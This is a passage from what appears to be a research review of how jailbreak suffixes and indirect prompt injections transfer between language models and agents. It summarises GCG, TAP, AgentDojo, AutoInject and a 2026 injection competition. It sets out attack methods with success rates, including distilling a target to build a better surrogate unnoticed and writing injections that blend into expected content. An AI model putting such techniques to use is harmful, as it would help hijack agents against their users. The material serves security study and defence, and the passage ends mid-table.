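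Two features of the experiment make the gap harder to interpret. Genetic AutoDAN starts from a hand-written jailbreak that worked without any search on 36.2% of requests for Guanaco and 34.2% for Vicuna, so about half of its transfer success on those models could come from the starting prompt. GCG was at a disadvantage because it searched for each suffix using one request and one model, for up to 1,000 steps. Zou and colleagues had used 25 requests and at least two models, and saw signs of overfitting within 500 steps.

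However, the starting prompt cannot explain the result on GPT-3.5, where it worked on only 0.4% of requests. The prompts that genetic AutoDAN built on Llama 2 succeeded on GPT-3.5 65.8% of the time, and GCG's prompts succeeded 16.5% of the time. The search evidently found something that the two models shared.

Transfer success depended much more on the target model than on the surrogate used to build the prompts. Prompts built on Vicuna and on Llama 2 had almost the same success rate against Guanaco, while prompts built on Vicuna or Guanaco transferred poorly to Llama 2. A high transfer rate between two weakly defended models is therefore weak evidence of how well prompts will transfer to a well-defended one.

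### Universal suffixes that do not transfer

Meade, Patel and Reddy tested GCG suffixes on 13 open models in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (2024). They reran GCG on the combinations of surrogates that had worked best for Zou and colleagues, and built three suffixes for each combination. They reported how much each suffix raised the success rate above that of the bare request. This matters for models that sometimes answer harmful requests without a suffix.

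Some suffixes transferred to two open models, Guanaco-7B and MPT-7B-Chat. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, Gemma-7B and one version of Starling-7B, the average gain was zero. Suffixes did not transfer reliably in either direction between the 7-billion-parameter and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, although Meta had trained both in much the same way.

Part of this failure came from suffixes that barely worked on the model they were optimised on. On Llama-2-13B-Chat, suffixes optimised directly on the model raised its success rate by only four percentage points on average, and two of the three got no harmful answers after 24 hours of search. A suffix that does not work on its own surrogate is unlikely to work on another model. This does not explain why the suffixes from Vicuna failed to transfer, because Vicuna is easy to attack.

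Developers had trained all the resistant models for safety by preference optimisation, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. The models that GCG broke easily had only learned to imitate examples of good answers. To test whether imitation was enough, Meade and colleagues took the base version of Llama 2, before any safety training, and fine-tuned it on answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat. The resulting model refused ordinary harmful requests almost as reliably as the original, giving harmful answers to 0.2% of them on average, but GCG found working suffixes for it within the first few steps. A model's refusals in normal use are a poor guide to whether it will resist a transferred string.

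Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 reported in 2023, but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They do not dispute the 2023 results, but they do dispute that a GCG suffix will reliably work on other models. They note that suffixes that transfer to well-trained models may exist.

Tests on newer models also find large differences between targets. In *JailBound*'s results, OpenAI's and Anthropic's closed models had the lowest transfer rates. Several open models, including Qwen3.5-9B, were among the most susceptible, and Google's Gemini models were in between. In tests on simulated agents, Hofer and colleagues found that GCG strings built on a small Qwen model kept some of their effect on other Qwen models but succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

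### Shared training data

Zou and colleagues suspected that their attack worked so well on GPT-3.5 because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and earlier research on image classifiers had found that attacks transfer unusually well between a model and its distilled copy. If they are right, the attack's low success rate against Claude 2 is less reassuring, since none of the surrogates was distilled from Claude. They proposed testing the idea by distilling other commercial models and checking whether attacks on those models also improved.

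Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, ran a version of this test on open models. They collected a target model's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions and trained a surrogate from a different family to imitate them. They mixed in the surrogate's own refusals of harmful requests to keep it from forgetting its safety training. The target received no harmful requests during this preparation.

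Transfer improved in all three pairs of models tested, both for a fixed collection of known jailbreaks and for GCG suffixes optimised on the surrogate. This is good evidence that a model becomes a better surrogate by imitating the target, even if only on harmless topics. The experiment does not show that shared training data explains the 2023 results, because it did not include GPT-3.5 or Vicuna.

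The experiment also makes it harder to separate attacks that need no access to the target from those that need text-only access. Distillation takes tens of thousands of queries, but none of them looks like an attack, so a provider that watches for refused requests would not notice it.

Shared data cannot fully explain transfer, since suffixes built on Vicuna and Guanaco also worked on PaLM 2 and Claude Instant 1. Zou and colleagues also built suffixes on models trained on Claude's outputs. These suffixes had the highest average success across a group of targets, which would be surprising if a surrogate helped only against the model it imitates.

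### Shared representations

Another explanation is that models of different origins come to organise text internally in similar ways, and that jailbreaks exploit this similarity. A model turns each prompt into a long list of numbers called a representation. The lists can differ in length between models, so researchers compare how each model arranges the same set of prompts.

Angell and colleagues gave 10,000 harmless prompts to 20 open models. For each prompt, they found the 100 others whose representations were closest to it, and then measured how far two models agreed:

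similarity = (neighbour pairs in both models) / (neighbour pairs in either model)

They also tested 10,329 jailbreak prompts on each model, with ten replies per prompt. A jailbreak's strength on the surrogate was its average harmfulness score over those replies, and it counted as a success on the target if any of the ten scored above 0.5. The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. The predictions were never poor for very similar models, and they were good for some dissimilar pairs too. In the distillation experiment, similarity and transfer rose together, with similarity going from 0.28 to 0.42 in one case.

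This score measures how well the attacker can tell which prompts will transfer, not how many do. A target could resist nearly every prompt and still give a high score if the few that succeeded were the strongest on the surrogate.

*AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein et al., 2026) compared the similarity of models with the success rate of GCG suffixes transferred between them, using 13 models from three families. Within a family, the rank correlation was +0.91 on the paper's main similarity measure, so suffixes tended to transfer better between more similar models. Between families, it was −0.34, and three other similarity measures also gave negative correlations. If similarity were the main cause of transfer, the correlation between families should have been positive too.

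Similarity between two models is the same in both directions, so it also cannot explain why prompts often transfer better in one direction than the other. Both studies average the two directions for each pair of models, so their correlations cannot show this difference.

Wertheizer and colleagues then trained a small add-on to a model so that its representations of harmful prompts would differ from those of another model. On Mistral-7B, the success rate of transferred GCG suffixes fell from 36% to 1.1%. However, the training also pushed harmful prompts towards refusal, which would lower the rate on its own. When they used only the part of the training that reduces similarity, success fell to nearly zero, but at that strength the model's ordinary answers also got worse. The complete method also lowered the success of attacks optimised directly on the modified model in 21 of 25 tests, so it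 may have made the models harder to attack in general as well as less similar.

### Why attacks on internal representations do not transfer

If similar representations help a text to transfer, one might expect an attack on the representations themselves to transfer even better. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, argue that it generally will not, and give a short proof for a simplified network. The network turns an input x into a representation φ(x) and then into an output:

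output = w · φ(x)

One network outputs w · φ(x), where φ(x) is its representation of the input x. A second network uses Q⁻¹φ(x) as its representation and Qᵀw in place of w, where Q is an invertible matrix. The two changes cancel out, so both networks give the same output for every input, and any text that fools one also fools the other. But if an attacker adds the same change δ directly to each network's representation, the first output changes by w · δ and the second by w · Qδ, which are usually different.

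If Q is a random rotation in H dimensions, the best possible change for the first network has, on average, about √(2/(πH)) times as large an effect on the second. For H = 4,096, a typical size for a language model, this is 1.2%, and the effect is equally likely to be in the wrong direction.

The experimental results are mostly consistent with the proof. Gupta and colleagues attacked language models with soft prompts, which are lists of numbers fed to the model in place of words. A soft prompt built on one model was nearly always useless on independently developed models. It did transfer among 13 versions of one Llama model, fine-tuned by different amounts or in different ways, because the versions' representations still pointed in almost the same directions. The researchers acknowledge as a limitation that the soft prompts varied a lot in strength from run to run.

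Gupta and colleagues also built GCG suffixes on pairs of models that process both images and text, and tried them on 14 others. Success ranged from 0 to 100% for a single suffix and tended to be higher for models built on the same language model. Earlier studies had found that adversarial images hardly transfer between such models. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the component that translates images into the language model's representations, which works differently in each model.

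The proof is consistent with the work on similarity. Rotating a model's internal representations does not change which prompts are neighbours, so comparing neighbours can detect that two models organise text alike even if the numbers in their representations look unrelated. This similarity is enough for a text to transfer, but a change made directly to the representations transfers only if the two models also use the same directions.

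### The refusal direction

Some suffixes transfer while others built on the same surrogate do not, and similarity between whole models does not explain the difference. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the refusal direction does. This direction is the difference between a model's average representation of harmful prompts and its average representation of harmless ones. Earlier work found that adding it to a representation makes a model refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model answer harmful ones.

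They generated 10,000 GCG suffixes for each of four small open models, 100 for each of 100 harmful requests, and tried them on requests other than the ones they had been built for. Three quantities helped to predict which combinations worked. If v is the refusal direction, r the representation of the bare request and r′ its representation with the suffix, they are:

- Refusal connectivity, r · v: how strongly the request alone points towards refusal.
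- Suffix push, r · v − r′ · v: how far the suffix moves it away from refusal.
- Orthogonal shift: how far the suffix moves it at right angles to v.

The table gives the strength of each predictor when all three are in the same statistical model. A value of 1.06 means that an increase of one standard deviation in the predictor multiplies the odds of success by e^1.06, or about 2.9. The first four columns are for new requests on the same language model, and the last is for a different language model.

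| Predictor | Qwen 2.5 3B | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 to Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (not significant) | −1.26 |
| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 | 1.34 |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Suffix push is the only one of the three with a clear effect in the same direction in every column. Requests that point strongly towards refusal are harder to jailbreak on most of the models. The orthogonal shift helps on some models and hurts on others. A suffix built for one request is not much more likely to work on a request with a similar meaning than on an unrelated one.

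Ball and colleagues also changed GCG's loss to favour suffixes with a larger push. On Llama 3.2, the best setting raised the share of successful combinations from 1.4% to 2.1%, but stronger settings lowered it to below 1.4%. This supports the idea that the push helps cause success, but the effect is small compared with the correlations.

The evidence on transfer between models is much more limited, since it comes from one pair. The predictors worked for suffixes transferred from Llama 3.2 to Qwen. In the other direction, too few suffixes succeeded for any predictor to be significant. Computing the predictors also requires access to a model's internal representations, so an attacker with only a surrogate could measure the push on the surrogate but would have to assume it was similar on the target.

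Llama 3.2 was harder to jailbreak than Qwen, and suffixes built on it transferred better. *Reasoning-targeted Jailbreak Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar imbalance for a different automated attack. Prompts built on OpenAI's o4-mini transferred better to Qwen2.5-Max than prompts built on Qwen2.5-Max did to o4-mini, where success fell to 40% on one set of questions. Between Qwen2.5-Max and DeepSeek-R1, success on the same questions was about 90% in both directions.

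### The 2026 competition on indirect prompt injection

The largest body of evidence on this imbalance comes from attacks that people wrote. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan AI, with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded.

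In each of the 41 scenarios, the participant controlled part of the material an agent reads, such as an email, a web page or a code file. In one, the agent was checking a user's inbox for urgent messages, and the planted text had to make it mark a message about an important deadline as read. Attacks also had to stay hidden. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action, and a judge model checked whether its final answer revealed the attack.

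Participants had text-only access but nearly complete knowledge of the task, far more than a typical outside attacker would have. They saw the conversation up to the point where their text would appear and knew the exact action they had to cause. After each attempt, they could read the agent's response and revise their text before submitting it for judging. The organisers also asked for providers' additional safety filters to be turned off. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the results as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single planted message.

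The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates depend partly on who attacked each model and how persistently, although most models had a similar number of attackers.

To measure transfer, the researchers selected 2,679 successful attacks, at most nine for each combination of model and scenario. They ran each attack once on all 13 models and two more, but ran only 2,449 on the four models that cannot process images. The attacks worked 53% of the time on Qwen3 VL 235B, 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro and 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5.

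The results differed greatly according to where an attack came from:

| Attacks that had beaten | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (44 attacks) | At least 50%, on a rerun | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Above 10% | 12–69% across all targets |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 1–5% | Above 10% on every one |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

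Attacks on the Claude and GPT models worked at least half the time when repeated on the same model. Attacks that had beaten the most robust model worked about as often on other models. Attacks on the more vulnerable models were useful mainly against other vulnerable models.

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks that get past strong safety training have to exploit a more basic weakness in how models follow instructions, one that other models share. One sign of shared weaknesses is that a single template worked with minimal changes in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. All 63 attacks that used it came from one participant.

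Selection could produce much of the same pattern. If some attacks are generally stronger than others, the few that beat the hardest model will be among the strongest and should beat easier models too. Differences between scenarios may also contribute. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in only 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main part of the competition, and those may be the ones in which every model is easiest to fool. A fairer comparison would use attacks on other models from the same scenarios.

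The sample is also small. With 44 attacks run once each, the percentages in the first row have a margin of error of 12 to 15 points either way. Participants often adapted a strategy from one model to another, which could make attacks look more transferable than if each participant had seen only one model. Still, the difference between models is too large for chance to explain. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44–81% of the time on other models, while those from every other model except Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked at most 10% of the time on Opus 4.5.

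These rates can't be assumed to hold for automated attacks. People wrote the competition's attacks in ordinary language and could use everything the agent said to improve them. The competition also tested transfer only with attacks that had already succeeded once. When Meade and colleagues built GCG suffixes on robust models, they found no consistent transfer to other models, but many of those suffixes had also failed on the models they were built on.

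That first success takes an attacker the most effort. On Claude Opus 4.5, participants needed around 200 attempts per success, even though they knew the task fully and could learn from the agent's replies. Nobody outside Anthropic can download that model and attack it in private, so an attacker who used it as a surrogate would keep the failed attempts away from the target's provider but would have to send them to Anthropic.

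## Adapting the attacks from chatbots to agents

A jailbreak search can aim for a response that begins by agreeing to the request. Agreement helps much less in an attack on an agent, because the attacker gains nothing until the agent calls the right tool with the right arguments. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) point out in *Learning to Inject* that a higher probability of agreement does not imply the right tool call.

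Hofer and colleagues measured how well two chatbot jailbreak methods work against agents. They adapted GCG, which uses gradients to choose token replacements, and TAP, in which an attacker model writes and revises the prompts, and ran both against the same simulated agents. GCG needs the agent's weights, while TAP needs only its replies, so the comparison also gives some idea of how much access to the weights helps.

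### A sentence or a tool call

GCG needs a target text. *Automated Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Agents* (Hofer, 2025), the master's thesis from which the study grew, gives several reasons not to use the obvious choice, the tool call itself. The call is a structured record of the tool's name and arguments, long and full of brackets and quotation marks, and the search has to make every token likely. Agents normally write a sentence before they call a tool, so the search also has to suppress that sentence. Some goals take several calls, and the attacker can't write the later ones in advance if they depend on what the earlier ones return, such as the ID of a file that the agent first has to find.

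The researchers therefore had a language model turn each goal into a sentence in which the agent says it will carry the goal out. On a reduced set of tasks with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, strings optimized to produce that sentence succeeded in about 13% of runs, compared with about 5% for strings optimized to produce the exact tool call. The share of tasks with at least one success differed less, at about 35% and 30%. The adapted GCG still optimizes for agreement, but the agreement is more specific than a jailbreak needs.

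### Text inside a long context

GCG's loss depends on the whole prompt, and an injection can come after thousands of tokens of instructions, tool descriptions and other text. To reconstruct this context, Hofer put a unique marker at every place where an attacker could write, ran the agent on the user's task and noted which marker the agent saw first. Hofer then used everything up to and including the tool result with that marker as the fixed part of the prompt.

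An outside attacker can do this only with a copy of the agent and a good guess at the user's request, but Hofer argues that the attacker needs less knowledge than it seems. The developer's instructions already tell the model how to call tools, and the tool descriptions list the arguments, so the planted text only has to make the model use this information. An attacker who is unsure of the details can search for text that works in many plausible contexts.

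The text also has to reach the model intact after passing through other software. The researchers allowed only printable ASCII characters and rejected any candidate whose tokens changed when converted to text and back. This removed an average of 8.6% of GCG's candidates at each step. Hofer later concluded that such small token changes had little effect on whether an attack worked.

### AgentDojo

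The simulated agents come from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the benchmark introduced earlier, which checks the state of simulated accounts after each run. It has four applications, and the agent uses tools to read and change their data, such as an inbox or a list of bank transactions. Some of this data, such as the body of an email or the text of a web page, contains placeholders for the attacker's text. A user task is an ordinary request, such as paying a bill stored in a file. An injection task is an attacker's goal, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Each test combines one user task with one injection task from the same application.

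| Application | Tools | User tasks | Injection tasks | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team messages, web pages) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel (hotels, flights, restaurants) | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

These are the numbers for the first version. The version that Chen and colleagues used has 949 combinations.

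After each run, one short program checks whether the agent completed the user's task and another checks whether it achieved the attacker's goal. Debenedetti and colleagues decided against a judge model because an injection strong enough to fool the agent might fool the judge as well. Partial success counts as failure. One travel goal requires the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal information to the attacker. GPT-4o often did one but never both, so the attack's success rate on that goal was 0%.

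AgentDojo also reports how many user tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks it. A low attack success rate means little without this figure, because a model that handles tools badly will also fail at the attacker's task. In the 2024 tests, more capable models tended to be easier to attack, which Debenedetti and colleagues attribute to weaker models being unable to carry out the attacker's task. Hofer and colleagues suspect the same of Gemma3-4B, which resisted their attacks better than Qwen3-4B but also completed fewer ordinary tasks.

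The strongest of the benchmark's hand-written attacks presents the attacker's goal as an important message that the agent must deal with first, and addresses the model and the user by name. Against GPT-4o, it succeeded 47.7% of the time with both names right and 45.8% with no names. With either name wrong, the rate fell to about 23%. An attacker who is unsure of the user's name therefore has far more to lose than to gain by guessing it.

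Attack success also depends on what the user asks for. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts user tasks by how much they leave to outside content. Some requests specify the action and every detail. Others specify the action but leave a detail, such as the amount of a bill, to a file, and a few tell the agent to do whatever a document says. On GPT-4o-mini without any defence, the hand-written attack succeeded in 87.5% of cases in the last group, and in 63.9% and 43.3% of cases in the other two. An average over the whole benchmark therefore depends on its mix of requests, and Ma and colleagues note that people typically leave details to the agent.

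### GCG and TAP on 80 task pairs

Hofer and colleagues chose five user tasks and four injection tasks from each application, giving 20 combinations per application and 80 in total. The targets were Qwen3-4B, Gemma3-4B and GPT-5. GCG optimised 15 tokens before and 15 tokens after a plain statement of the attacker's goal. TAP used GPT-5 as the attacker model and GPT-5-mini as the judge. After each attempt, the attacker model received the judge's grade, the agent's full reply and its tool calls, so this version of TAP has text-only access to the target.

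Both methods had a single-task form, which builds a text for one known pair of user task and attacker's goal, and a universal form, which builds a reusable opening and ending that can go around any goal. For every task pair, the researchers ran four independent searches and tested each resulting text six times. The table shows the share of all test runs in which the agent did what the attacker wanted.

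| Attack | Qwen3-4B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, single-task | 23.0% | Below 1% |
| GCG, universal | 24.1% | Below 1% |
| TAP, single-task | 44.6% | 4.5% |
| TAP, universal | 45.2% | 4.7% |

GPT-5's weights are not public, so the GCG figures for GPT-5 come from strings built on the open models. TAP has no results for Gemma3-4B because the researchers could not find a way to serve that model with working tool calls.

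On Qwen3-4B, TAP, which saw only the model's replies, did almost twice as well as GCG, which used its weights. The two methods started from very different places, so this result doesn't show that weights are useless to an attacker. GCG began with random tokens around a plain statement of the goal. TAP's attacker model could write the whole text, drawing on its existing knowledge of persuasion and a list of manipulation strategies from earlier research. Against a target this weak, TAP sometimes hardly had to search. One of its universal texts for Qwen3-4B was the first candidate it wrote, and it succeeded in 56.9% of its test runs. That search took 87 requests and about six minutes.

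GCG, for its part, often failed to reach its own target sentence. The thesis reports the final loss of 816 GCG strings and whether each of them ever worked when tested:

| Final loss | Strings | Worked at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 9 | 44.4% |
| 1–2 | 52 | 40.4% |
| 2–3 | 74 | 28.4% |
| 3–4 | 51 | 27.5% |
| Above 4 | 630 | 17.1% |

More than three quarters of the searches ended with a loss above 4. A better search would probably help, but the gain would be limited because more than half of the strings with the lowest losses never worked either. Some of the successes at high loss may have had little to do with the optimised tokens, since Hofer suggests that plainly stating the goal was sometimes enough.

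The averages also combine very different results across applications. Single-task TAP succeeded in about 67% of runs in Slack on Qwen3-4B, and Workspace was the hardest application to attack. A plain statement of the goal worked about 25% of the time in Slack and 20% in Banking, but almost never in the other two applications. In Workspace, universal GCG did at least as well as TAP.

Qwen3-4B often obeyed texts that claimed authority and ordered it to drop the user's task, but GPT-5 mostly ignored such orders. The texts that succeeded against GPT-5 either looked like content the agent expected to find, such as payment details in a bill, or presented the harmful action as a step that the user's task required. Hofer and colleagues note that a defender can look for the language of orders, but text that fits its surroundings is much harder to detect.

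GPT-5 also often asked for more details instead of acting, even when the planted text told it not to. AgentDojo has no user who could answer, so these runs count as failed attacks. Chen and colleagues saw the same behavior in Claude Haiku 4.5, which asked for clarification so consistently that the benchmark's procedure broke down. A low attack success rate on AgentDojo therefore partly reflects how readily a model asks questions. In real use, the question would go to the user, who might notice the attack or might just say yes.

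### How 4.7% and 30% can both be right

Universal TAP succeeded in only 4.7% of runs on GPT-5, but it succeeded at least once on 30% of the task pairs. Hofer and colleagues call the second figure Success@N, the share of task pairs on which at least one attack succeeds "within N separate optimization and evaluation attempts". N is 4, which seems to mean that each task pair got four attempts.

The 30% figure makes sense only if each of the four attempts includes all six test runs of its text, which gives 24 runs per task pair. With an average success rate of 4.7%, four single runs per pair would be expected to succeed on at most 18.8% of the pairs (4 × 4.7%), even if no pair succeeded more than once.

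The rest is arithmetic. There were 80 × 24, or 1,920, runs in all:

| TAP on GPT-5 | Successful runs | Task pairs with a success | Success rate on those pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-task | About 86 | About 11 of 80 | About 32% |
| Universal | About 90 | 24 of 80 | About 16% |

The two forms had almost the same number of successes, but the successes were distributed differently across task pairs. The universal texts worked about one time in six on 24 pairs and never on the other 56. If every pair had been equally vulnerable, with an independent 4.7% chance of success on each run, 24 runs per pair would have produced at least one success on about 69% of the pairs (1 − 0.953²⁴), rather than the observed 30%. GPT-5 was therefore much more vulnerable on some tasks than on others.

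An attacker who plants one text that an agent reads once should expect something like the 4.7%. The 30% would apply to an attacker who could plant four different texts and have the agent read each one six times during the same task. Planted text that many users' agents will read, such as a review on a popular site, comes closer to the 30% case, although those users will not all have given their agents the same task.

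### One text for many tasks

The universal searches used 18 of the 80 task pairs, six each from Workspace, Banking and Slack, and none from Travel. On Qwen3-4B, universal texts did about as well as texts built for a known request, so an attacker who didn't know the user's request lost very little. Universal GCG's slight lead is not evidence that general texts are better, because it rests on four strings and Hofer attributes it to one search that happened to find an unusually good one.

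How well the universal attacks generalize depends on the target model. On Qwen3-4B, universal TAP was nearly as successful in Travel, which was not used in its search, as in the other applications. Universal GCG's success rate fell considerably more on tasks outside its search. On GPT-5, universal TAP still worked on new task combinations within the three applications used in its search, but it never succeeded in Travel. All 24 vulnerable task pairs were therefore in those three applications, where they made up 40% of the total. To attack GPT-5 this way, an attacker would at least have to know what kind of assistant the victim uses.

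### Candidates, requests and hours

A GCG search tested 256 candidates in each of up to 800 steps. TAP started from three conversations and generated three candidates in each. In each of four more rounds, it generated three variations on each of the eight best candidates, for a total of at most 105 candidates (9 + 4 × 24).

| Method | Most candidates per search | Average time, single-task | Average time, universal |
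|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 204,800 | 1.5 hours | 21.9 hours |
| TAP | 105 | 0.6 hours | 2.4 hours |

Counting candidates overstates the gap between GCG and TAP, because each TAP candidate takes more work to test. The attacker tests a GCG candidate by running the model once on their own hardware. A TAP candidate needs an attacker model to write it, an agent to respond and a judge to grade the response, and for a universal text the last two steps are repeated for every training task. In one universal search against GPT-5, 105 candidates took 7,665 requests and 5.2 hours, and the resulting text failed completely. The settings given in the thesis imply that 3,780 of those requests went to the target itself, because the search tried each candidate twice on each of 18 tasks.

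The hours aren't strictly comparable either. GCG's were spent on a single high-end graphics processor, while TAP's depended on how fast OpenAI's servers answered.

### Random replacements instead of gradients

Hofer and colleagues also ran a version of GCG that proposed token replacements at random instead of using the gradient, but was otherwise identical. On the Slack and Workspace tasks with Qwen3-4B, it succeeded in about 33% of runs and on about 67% of task pairs, compared with about 25% and 50% for normal GCG. The loss fell at almost the same pace in both versions.

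Both versions vary a lot from run to run, so Hofer does not conclude that random search is better. But the result agrees with Nurlanov and colleagues' finding that a search without gradients matched GCG for jailbreaks. Like that search, the random version needs only score access, though few commercial services return the probabilities it would use.

The target in this test was a sentence of agreement. Gradients might still help an attacker who aims for less probable text, such as the exact tool call.

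### A stronger attacker model

The researchers repeated all the TAP experiments with GPT-5-mini in place of GPT-5 as the attacker model:

| Target | Form of TAP | GPT-5-mini as attacker | GPT-5 as attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Single-task | 36.6% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | Universal | 10.7% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 | Single-task | 2.8% | 4.5% |
| GPT-5 | Universal | 0.4% | 4.7% |

The stronger attacker model helped somewhat with single tasks and far more with universal texts. Hofer and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of universal texts, which have to work in many situations at once.

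Some of the difference may come from refusals rather than lack of skill. When GPT-5-mini was used to write injections, about 47% of its searches at first ended with an empty text or a refusal, and about 23% still did after the researchers changed its instructions. Occasionally it returned text that looked like an injection but warned the target that it was being attacked. GPT-5 refused less often. A capable model that declines to help may therefore be no more useful to an attacker than a weak one.

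The advantage of text-only search over gradients depends partly on using GPT-5 as the attacker model. With GPT-5-mini instead, universal TAP did less than half as well on Qwen3-4B as universal GCG, which reached 24.1%. Single-task TAP stayed ahead of GCG with either attacker model.

TAP's judge was also a weak point, because it graded only the agent's first response and gave credit for partial progress. On GPT-5, only 29.4% of the attacks it approved worked, an even lower share than on Qwen3-4B. The researchers think a better-calibrated judge could make TAP considerably stronger.

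### GCG strings on other models

To measure transfer, Hofer and colleagues took GCG strings built on Qwen3-4B and used them unchanged on seven other models:

| Target | Single-task strings | Universal strings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (surrogate) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
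| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Below 2% | Below 2% |

The rates for Qwen3-4B are much higher than the 23–24% in the main experiment because the researchers selected 20 task pairs on which GCG had succeeded. An attacker who tried every string on Qwen3-32B would therefore do worse than the table suggests.

Within the Qwen family, size offered little protection. Qwen3-235B has almost 60 times as many parameters as the surrogate, yet the strings still worked on it about a quarter of the time. A company that builds an agent on a large open model should therefore assume that attackers can develop their attacks on a smaller model from the same family.

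The experiment used only GCG strings built on a single surrogate model. The researchers acknowledge that strings built on several models at once might transfer better. The experiment also does not show whether readable texts from TAP would have transferred from one model family to another.

Chen and colleagues tested how well other kinds of text transfer. Their method, AutoInject, trains a small language model to write short additions to a plain statement of the attacker's goal. They developed additions on GPT-5-nano and tried them on other models, using eight task pairs from all four applications. The success rate was 48.3% on GPT-4o-mini and 55.8% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which belongs to a different model family. When they kept one injection task and varied the user task within Banking, the rate was similar on GPT-4o-mini, at 45.0%, but only 1.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. With so few tasks, the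 choice of tasks can decide the result. The direction of transfer may also matter, since these texts were developed on a fairly robust model and Hofer and colleagues' on a very vulnerable one.

### Later and competing results

No independent group appears to have repeated the comparison of GCG and TAP on agents. Hofer and colleagues point out that Nasr and colleagues also found gradient methods the least effective kind of attack on AgentDojo. Chen and colleagues, who work in the same laboratory at ETH Zurich, compared AutoInject with several other methods on Qwen3-4B but took the figures for GCG and TAP from Hofer's thesis:

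| Attack | Success on Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|
| Goal stated plainly | 11.2% |
| Goal between random characters | 9.7% |
| GCG | 23.0% |
| Random changes, guided by a feedback model | 30.0% |
| TAP | 36.6% |
| Evolutionary search | 40.0% |
| AutoInject | 42.5% |

The table's TAP figure matches the one for GPT-5-mini as the attacker model. With GPT-5 as the attacker, single-task TAP reached 44.6%, which would put it at the top of the table. AutoInject leads evolutionary search by two of the 80 task pairs. The table still supports the broader pattern that methods that use a language model to write the attack text do better than GCG on this target.

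AutoInject trains its attacker with GRPO, which provides no training signal when every prompt in a group fails. It therefore has a feedback model compare each new prompt with the best one so far, and adds to the reward the probability that the new prompt is better. On the Banking tasks with GPT-5-nano as the target, the full method succeeded 36.6% of the time, compared with 25.0% without the comparisons and 17.4% without comparisons or training. On the weaker GPT-4.1-nano, all versions succeeded between 88% and 98% of the time, so the comparisons mattered only where success was rare.

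These rates are not directly comparable with those of Hofer and colleagues. AutoInject makes up to 260 attempts on each task pair and stops once the agent has completed both the attacker's task and the user's. If the reported rates count a pair as a success when any attempt succeeded, they are closer to Success@N than to the success rate of a single run.

Ma and colleagues, a separate group, found that a search on AgentDojo can work with even less feedback. In AutoDojo, the attacker learns only how often a text succeeded. Because agents with different user tasks read the same planted text, the number of successes gives the search a graded score:

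score(a) = number of user tasks during which the agent carries out the attacker's goal

AutoDojo succeeded 52.4% of the time against GPT-4o-mini without defences, using six rounds of revision by Gemini 3.1 Pro. The best of four earlier automated attacks succeeded 23.1% of the time with the same number of test runs. One of those four, AgentVigil, had scored 71% on AgentDojo in an earlier evaluation that Hofer cites, which shows that such figures depend strongly on the budget and the target.

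However, GPT-4o-mini is easy to attack. AgentDojo's fixed, hand-written attack, which is publicly available, succeeded on it in at least 43% of cases for every type of user task, more often than the earlier automated attacks did. On the newer Claude Haiku 4.5, the same attack succeeded in 0.3% of cases.

The same caution applies to Hofer and colleagues' results. Their full comparison of GCG and TAP covers only one model, with four billion parameters, and GPT-5, their only frontier target for TAP, has since been superseded. They also tested only one method from each family because they considered alternatives such as genetic AutoDAN to differ only in search strategy. But genetic AutoDAN needs output probabilities, which neither GCG nor TAP relies on in the same way. The study's only evidence about an attacker with score access to an agent comes from the test with random replacements, which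 used 40 task pairs and one small model.

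## What the attacker can write, see and repeat in an agent

AgentDojo inserts the attacker's text into what the agent reads and lets researchers rerun the agent as often as they like. Outside a benchmark, an attacker first has to get text into the agent's prompt, and the route they use also affects what they can see afterwards.

| Route | What the attacker needs | What the attacker usually sees |
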